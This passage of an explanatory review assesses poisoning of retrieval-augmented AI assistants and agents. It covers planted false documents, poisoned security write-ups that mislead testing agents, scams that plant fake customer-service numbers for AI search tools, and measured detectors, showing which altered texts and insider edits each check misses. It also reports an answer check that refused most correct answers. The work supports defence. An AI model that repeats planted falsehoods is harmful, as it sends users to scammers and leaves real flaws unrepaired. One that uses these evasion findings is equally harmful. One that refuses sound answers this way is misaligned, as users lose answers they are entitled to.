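In a more direct measurement, a rerun with 100 questions from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the defended system endorsed the false claim for 46.9% of questions, compared with 2.0% in the main test. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to the new questions, which brought up more groups of planted documents that agreed with each other. The rate for the undefended system hardly changed (62.0% and 65.3%), so the new questions don't seem to have been much easier to attack in general. The researchers consider the larger sample more reliable,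 which suggests the headline figure of 2.1% is too optimistic.

The number of false documents in the main test is also unclear. The paper describes planting one per question, but the system retrieved 238 planted documents for 50 SciFact questions, or nearly five per question.

Yu and colleagues improved the auditor by having it also use the model's own knowledge to judge whether each claim was plausible. This cut the attack's success rate in the rerun from 46.9% to 26.5%. In another SciFact test, five planted documents per question presented the false claim as a recent correction. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions with no defence, 60% with the original auditor and 26% with the improved one. The original auditor therefore barely helped when all five documents agreed. The improved one would probably help less with the heat pump, because 12 and 24 months are both plausible warranty periods.

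### When one false document is enough

An attacker needs several documents only if true ones contradict the false claim. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), Park, Choi and Nam tested what happens when little or nothing contradicts such a claim. They studied AI agents that look for weaknesses in software and consult write-ups by security researchers. Companies can use such agents to test their own systems.

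The researchers planted one false write-up per case and checked whether the agent's strategy came to depend on it. Eleven cases were real vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Vulnerability and false claim | Cases | False claim adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well-documented vulnerability | 3 | 0 |
| Recent vulnerability, with a claim about how the running software behaves | 7 | 7 |
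| Recent vulnerability in Redis, about which the model knew enough to object | 1 | 0 |

An earlier model had accepted the claim about Redis, a widely used database program. Better knowledge can therefore protect a model, but only when that knowledge covers the claim.

Many of the false claims described a safeguard that supposedly blocked the attack. Classified by content, these claims are misleading context, like the invented servicing condition for the heat pump. An agent that believes in the safeguard may dismiss a real weakness, and a company relying on the agent would leave that weakness unrepaired. In other cases, the agent pursued a weakness that didn't exist or used a flawed method on a real one.

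Park and colleagues also used security puzzles, for which they could remove the correct write-ups. When only false write-ups were available, Claude adopted the false claim in all five puzzles tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. But when the complete system was tested on one of these puzzles, the agent rejected the claim after finding program code that contradicted the write-up.

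The seven-out-of-seven result is weaker evidence than it looks. Park and colleagues categorized the cases partly by whether the agent had adopted the claim, so the categories can't count as having predicted adoption. In some tests they also gave the false write-up directly to the agent. The results therefore show what agents do when their only evidence on a point is false, not how often this happens. It may happen quite often with a company's knowledge base, since a condition such as the surge-protector exception might appear on only one page.

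### Demonstrations on the open web

Journalists and researchers have shown that AI search tools can repeat claims from planted web pages. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. In his account, which SoylentNews reposted, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated the claim. This took less than 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

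The page gave a false name as the answer to a question, so it is closest to a direct value change, and the invented championship added misleading context. Germain could confirm the cause because he had written the page. The test did no harm beyond the false answers. India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules* reports that Google has since clarified in its spam policy that manipulating AI search answers breaks its rules.

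Germain's success may not be typical. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools for the English-language web cited it within a week, but the researchers' attempts with other topics mostly failed.

Such differences probably depend partly on how much true material already exists. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes "data voids", questions on which the web offers little reliable information for a chatbot to compare. A hot-dog ranking for journalists is an extreme case. The web tests by Choi and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since altered pages damaged answers about invented people far more than answers about real species.

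### A false story without an attacker

Documents can also corroborate one another by accident. When Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, asked the AI search tool Perplexity for recent news, it described a September 2025 Google update that never happened. She explains in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) that both cited sources were AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. More websites repeated the story, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools later described the update as real.

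Ray suspects that one AI-written article invented the update and automated websites copied it. If so, the many pages containing the claim all went back to one source, like two warranty documents altered by the same person. The content is misleading context because an invented event changes what readers conclude about Google's real rankings. Under OWASP's definition, this could count as unintentional poisoning. Ray confirmed the error by checking the citations, and she doesn't report any serious harm from it.

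### Fraud with planted phone numbers

Criminals have used planted pages to make money. In September 2026, researchers at the cybersecurity company Vigilance Security reported a campaign known as Dark Sourcery. Scammers publish false customer-service numbers for airlines, banks and travel companies, and AI search tools pass them on to customers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* attributes the campaign to hacker groups but doesn't name them.

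Each false number is a direct value change by insertion, because the company's own website still gives the correct one. The scammers also rely on apparent corroboration. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that they publish the same contact details in many places. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that these include university and government sites, forums and reviews. Deleting one post does little good, because other posts remain and archived copies can still reach the AI tools.

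The researchers confirmed the fraud by calling some of the numbers. The people who answered posed as customer-service staff, offered to help with flight bookings or bank accounts, and could then ask for payment card details. Globes reports that callers paid far more than the official rates.

Vigilance Security found 374 affected brands by its own count. This figure does not measure how often AI tools gave a false phone number or how many people called one, and the number of victims is unknown.

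### Why few cases become public

People can easily mistake an attack like this for a model error. At first, people took the false phone numbers for hallucinations, according to Toyo Keizai's *ネットに大量にばらまかれた｢嘘の電話番号｣→AIが信じて人間が詐欺の被害に…｢LLM電話番号汚染詐欺｣巧妙な手口*. That changed after Aurascape, a US security company, described them in December 2025 as a deliberate attack.

Even a documented report may not lead to action. Google told the Vigilance researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation also makes planted falsehoods easy to miss. If a false number appears in 10% of answers, someone who asks five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted replied that the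 problem wasn't their responsibility because nobody had breached their internal systems.

All these cases involve the open web, where outsiders can see both the planted pages and the answers. None is a confirmed case of an employee tampering with records that a company's assistant reads, or of a shared document misleading an office assistant. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice either. If an employee shortened the warranty period in the heat-pump company's documents, the company could restore the correct figure, blame the wrong answers on the software and tell nobody. The public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often insiders tamper with company records.

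## Which checks catch which type

Researchers usually test a check against a single kind of corrupted text, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that it catches other kinds. Giri and colleagues at Tampere University tested one detector on several kinds. It caught all the planted instructions, about half of the contradictions, a fifth of the subtle edits and none of the swapped names and numbers.

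Their categories only partly match the four types. An "entity swap" replaces a name or number inside a true passage, so it is a direct value change made by editing in place. "Subtle manipulation" adds false qualifiers or hedges, so it is a subtle factual edit. A "contradiction" adds a sentence to a true passage that conflicts with it. On the warranty page, "24 months" and a denial of it would appear together, whereas a contradiction-based availability attack can put different periods on different pages. A planted instruction is none of the four types, and no test used a false notice on a separate page.

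### How the Tampere detector works

The detector looks for five signals in the retrieved passages.

| Signal | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Wording | Phrases that try to override instructions or that announce a contradiction |
| Structure | Too many capital letters, suspicious repetition |
| Consistency within a passage | Conflict between the first and second halves |
| Consistency between passages | Conflict between any two retrieved passages |
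| Embedding outliers | A passage whose embedding is far from the average of the others |

The detector uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to find conflicts. The model classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The detector combines the five signals into P, an estimate of how likely the passages are to be poisoned, and gives more weight to passages closer to the question.

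Once the language model has written an answer, the detector calculates a Trust Index between 0 and 1:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the passages support the answer, and C measures how well the passages agree with each other. The detector flags the answer if T is below 0.5.

P can lower this score by at most 0.25, so a plainly poisoned passage could still pass if F and C were high. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply T by a second factor whenever P exceeds 0.70:

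d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

In their tests, P averaged about 0.99 for planted instructions and 0.32 for entity swaps. Suppose F and C are both 0.8 in each case. With the planted instruction, T is 0.60, and the extra factor of 0.61 reduces it to 0.37, so the detector flags the answer. With the swapped number, T is 0.77 and the extra factor doesn't apply, so the detector would trust an assistant that answered "12 months" from an altered warranty page. F helps the attacker here because the altered page supports the false answer.

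### Accuracy and small samples

In each run, the researchers asked 50 questions on a clean store and the same 50 on one where they had altered 30% of the documents. That gave 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector caught.

| Kind of change | Caught | Recall | 95% interval | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% | 1 | 99% |
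| Contradiction | 8 of 15 | 53.3% | 30–75% | 1 | 92% |
| Mixture of all four | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% | 0 | 91% |
| Subtle manipulation | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7–45% | 0 | 88% |
| Entity swap | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% | 0 | 85% |

The detector labeled every sample clean in the entity-swap test, so it caught none of the swaps. It still scored 85% accuracy because 85 of every 100 samples were clean, so that score doesn't show any ability to detect swaps. The 91% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the 85 clean samples plus six of the 15 poisoned ones. If only 1% of the samples had been poisoned, labeling every sample clean would have given 99% accuracy.

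With 15 poisoned samples, each one moves recall by almost seven percentage points, so the intervals are wide. Planted instructions are clearly easier to detect than the other kinds, but the interval for subtle manipulation overlaps with those for contradictions and entity swaps, so the order of these three is less certain. Giri and colleagues repeated the runs two to five times and got almost the same results. However, the repeats seem to have used the same 15 altered documents, because the random seed was fixed. They show that the detector is stable, but not that it would do equally well on other documents. Recall may also be slightly too low, because poisoned documents that the retriever never returned counted as misses.

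False alarms matter more when poisoning is rare. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions and a planted instruction affects ten of them. The detector would catch all ten, but at the table's rate of one false alarm per 85 clean samples, it would also raise about 118 false alarms.

The results also varied by setting. In the secure-coding knowledge base, the detector missed every weakened rule but caught seven of 12 entity swaps, because a changed identifier conflicted with neighbouring rules. It also wrongly flagged 17 of 68 clean samples in the same run. It caught none of the 12 contradictions, compared with more than half on the general questions.

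The detector's results also depended on which language model wrote the answers. With Qwen 3.5 35B, it wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples, and its 71% accuracy was lower than it would have been if it had labeled every sample clean. Qwen's answers were wordy and cautious, and an opening such as "Based on the provided context" lowers F even when the answer is correct. Choosing a separate threshold for each model helped, but an operator would need a set of known clean answers to choose it.

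### Wording filters and plain false statements

The detector did best on planted instructions, largely because they contain telltale phrases that plain false statements lack. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, August 2026) measured what happens when a filter has to judge a plain false statement. The study concerns an AI agent's memory, a store of past conversations that the agent searches much as a RAG system searches its knowledge base. The software tested, Aegis, is Karunanidhi's own product.

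For each of 120 questions about a user, a language model wrote a false answer and three short chat exchanges stating it. One false answer was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The resulting 360 false memories, which are direct value changes by insertion, made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

Aegis screens everything before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for suspicious instructions, and can use a language model to judge the content. It refused none of the 360 false memories. They came in groups of three, so the sample is closer to 120 independent cases than 360, but even with 120 cases, the true refusal rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

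The same filter caught 83% of planted instructions in a standard test, so it isn't simply a bad filter. The paper's abstract reports that figure alongside a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but the 1.5% is for the version without the language model. The full version, which caught the 83%, flagged 3.5% of the harmless text. Without the language model, the filter caught 62% of the planted instructions, all through the part that looks for secrets, which reacted to strings that resembled passwords. The rules for suspicious instructions added no detections on this test.

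Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not solve the problem, because a program can't usually tell from a sentence alone whether it is true. This argument is convincing for facts such as the number of playlists someone has or the warranty on one company's heat pump. A filter that uses a language model might recognise a false statement about a well-known public fact, but only by relying on what the model learned in training.

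### Embedding outliers

Checking embeddings instead of words doesn't help much with altered numbers, because changing a number hardly moves a passage's embedding. Patil ran a check based only on embeddings against 430 altered figures in US tax documents, and it missed 82% of them.

He also rebuilt three published defences from their descriptions and tested them on 100 altered passages from an artificial collection. Between 88% and 90% of the passages got through. This is weaker evidence, because the original programs might do better. The published version of one defence, RobustRAG, generates a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers, so a version that analyses embeddings is a poor test of it.

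Embedding checks are better at finding text unlike the rest of the knowledge base. Solanki and colleagues' program flagged every false rule about a simulated military site, though it might have flagged any unfamiliar rule.

### Comparing values across sources

RAGShield, the software that Patil built for tax and benefits information, compares the figures themselves. For the heat pump, it would work as follows:

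1. It reduces each numerical claim to the four fields described earlier: entity, attribute, value and unit. If a sentence doesn't name its subject, the software looks for it in the heading and nearby sentences.
2. It looks up the same entity and attribute in other documents. If the warranty page gives 12 and the manual and FAQ give 24, it marks the 12 as disputed.
3. It flags values that changed outside the usual revision period.
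4. It replaces a disputed passage with the most trusted passage that gives the majority value.

In a test with 100 altered passages, comparing values caught all of them, while the timing check alone caught 22. The timing check is still useful when a figure appears in only one document, because it doesn't need a second source.

The first version of RAGShield compared the embeddings of new documents with those already in the store, but it didn't check the existing documents for changes. When Patil simulated an insider who changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, it missed every change. He reported an attack success rate of 17.5% over 200 questions. For the later version, he reported zero successes in 430 attacks on the tax documents.

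The two rates measure different things. The 17.5% presumably reflects how many of the 200 questions the 20 altered passages affected. In the later tests, an attack counted as successful if the defence failed to block it, so the success rate without any defence was 100% by definition. By that measure, the insider's attack would also have had a 100% success rate against the first version, which blocked none of the changes. The software has therefore improved more than the drop from 17.5% to zero suggests, at least on the changes it was built to find.

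However, Patil generated all 430 attacks from the same tax documents he had used to improve the software. At first, the software could not identify the subject of 1,312 of the 2,205 numerical claims in these documents, and he added patterns until only five remained. A fairer test would use documents he had not worked with and changes made by someone else. Of the 139 altered claims he wrote to get around the software, 43 succeeded, each time because it failed to recognise the number.

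The evidence on false alarms is also limited. The software raised none on 100 Wikipedia passages, but these passages contained no government figures, so it had nothing to compare. A more useful test would measure how often it wrongly flags a genuine new tax amount that most documents don't yet include.

Like any majority vote, the comparison fails if most sources are false. In another test, the software detected 46% of altered claims when it compared them with three poisoned sources, and only 83% when it compared them with three correct ones. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the perfect score in the main test.

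### Three checks on building regulations

He tested a comparison with trusted values alongside a provenance filter and a check on the finished answer, in all eight combinations. The three checks work as follows:

- The provenance filter gives a low rank to any passage whose document is missing from a list of approved documents. The list also contains a hash of each document, a short code that changes if the text does.
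- The graph check compares numbers in the knowledge graph with 145 trusted statements from the regulations and removes relations that conflict with them.
- The answer check uses an NLI model to compare each sentence of the answer with the passages it cites. Unless they support the sentence, the system advises the user to consult the original document instead.

The attack was the one on the knowledge graph, whose content is closest to misleading context. It targeted 72 questions and did not target another 78. In the table, a refusal counts as an incorrect answer.

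| Checks in use | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance and answer | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
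| Graph and answer | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 32.1% or less |

The provenance filter doubled the share of correct answers to targeted questions without refusing any. It checks whether a passage comes from a list of allowed documents, not whether the passage is true. In one defended run, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the attacker's 360 documents, which weren't on the list. The few attacks that still succeeded got through the knowledge graph's descriptions, which the filter doesn't inspect.

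The filter also left accuracy unchanged on an unpoisoned store, but only in the setting used. The lower end of the confidence interval was a loss of 4.64 points, just inside the 5-point loss that He had agreed in advance to accept. A variant that compared the results with a different type of graph search lost 32 points.

The answer check was much more damaging. It caused the refusal rates of 69–80% mentioned earlier, and accuracy on the other questions fell by 58 to 74 points. It also withheld 73% of the answers to those other questions, so it wasn't reacting to the poison. In every case, the NLI model had failed to confirm a sentence from its source, and it never found a contradiction.

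The answers that passed were also less accurate than those of the undefended system. With only the answer check, the system was correct on 16.7% of the targeted questions it answered, compared with 42.1% without any defence. The check passed wrong answers that planted passages supported and refused many correct ones. Similarly, in the Tampere study, F alone caught none of the 15 poisoned samples in the mixture. Better calibration might reduce the refusals but not these misses.

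The graph check had no measurable effect. Its trusted statements covered only about half the questions, and the attack changed where a rule applied instead of the number in it.

### When the attacker has edit rights

All the attacks on the building-regulation system added documents from outside the approved list. An employee who edits the warranty page, by contrast, changes a page that is already on the list and may be authorised to do so. In the first version of RAGShield, checking signatures alone stopped outsiders completely. But insiders with valid signatures succeeded on 8% of questions, or 11% when they planned around the defence, the same rates as with no defence.

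Patil suggests storing a hash of every approved page and requiring a new approval for each change. This would reveal an in-place edit even if it altered only one word, which none of the content checks can guarantee. However, he did not test the idea. A hash also shows only that a page has changed, so someone still has to read the new version and notice that "from delivery" has become "from manufacture". None of the studies here measured how often reviewers notice such changes.

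Instead of blocking documents, a system can rank them lower if they come from a less trusted source. Aegis does this by adding a trust score to each memory's similarity to the question. Content from untrusted sources scores 0 for trust and ordinary internal content scores 0.7. Leaving aside the smaller terms in the formula, an untrusted memory comes out ahead if

its lead in similarity > 0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

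Aegis's default weights were 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, which made the required lead 0.175. The false memories had a lead of about 0.32, and the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.54. The share of correct answers rose from 30% to 47.5%.

The stronger setting failed badly when the true information came from an untrusted source. Even with no false memories in the store, it reduced correct answers from 86% to 4%, because none of the memories containing an answer reached the model. Most of the failed answers did at least state that the information was missing. If the heat-pump company labelled its outside supplier's genuine service manual as untrusted, the assistant might never use it.

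Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would both stop an attacker and keep useful untrusted content. This goes a little further than the data, because the study tested only two settings, and a required lead slightly above 0.32 would also have ranked these false memories below equally relevant internal ones. Karunanidhi proposes instead to limit how many untrusted passages can reach the model, but has not built this.

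### Types and checks compared

In the table below, "measured" entries come from experiments with that kind of check on that kind of text, and "inferred" entries follow from how the check works. The provenance filter does not depend on a document's claims, so its result for misleading context should also apply to the other types.

| Check | Direct value change | Subtle factual edit | Misleading context | Contradictions |
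|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampere detector | Caught 0 of 15 and 7 of 12 (measured) | Caught 3 of 15 and 0 of 12 (measured) | Misses a notice that no other passage contradicts (inferred) | Caught 8 of 15 and 0 of 12 within a single passage (measured) |
| Wording filter | Misses it (measured) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it unless it includes a command (inferred) | Misses conflicts between pages (inferred) |
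| Embedding outliers | Misses most (measured) | Misses most (inferred) | Catches text unlike the rest of the store (measured) | Misses most (inferred) |
| Comparison across sources | Catches it if most sources are correct (measured) | Misses a condition that only one page states (inferred) | Misses a false claim about where a rule applies (measured) | Finds the conflict, but may not identify the true page (inferred) |
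| List of approved documents | Blocks added pages (inferred) | Blocks added pages (inferred) | Blocks added pages (measured) | Blocks added pages (inferred) |
| Page hashes and edit history | Show that the page changed (inferred) | Show that the page changed (inferred) | Show that the notice is new (inferred) | Show which pages changed (inferred) |
| Answer against cited text | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Passes wrong answers and refuses many correct ones (measured) | Passes any figure that the cited page supports (inferred) |
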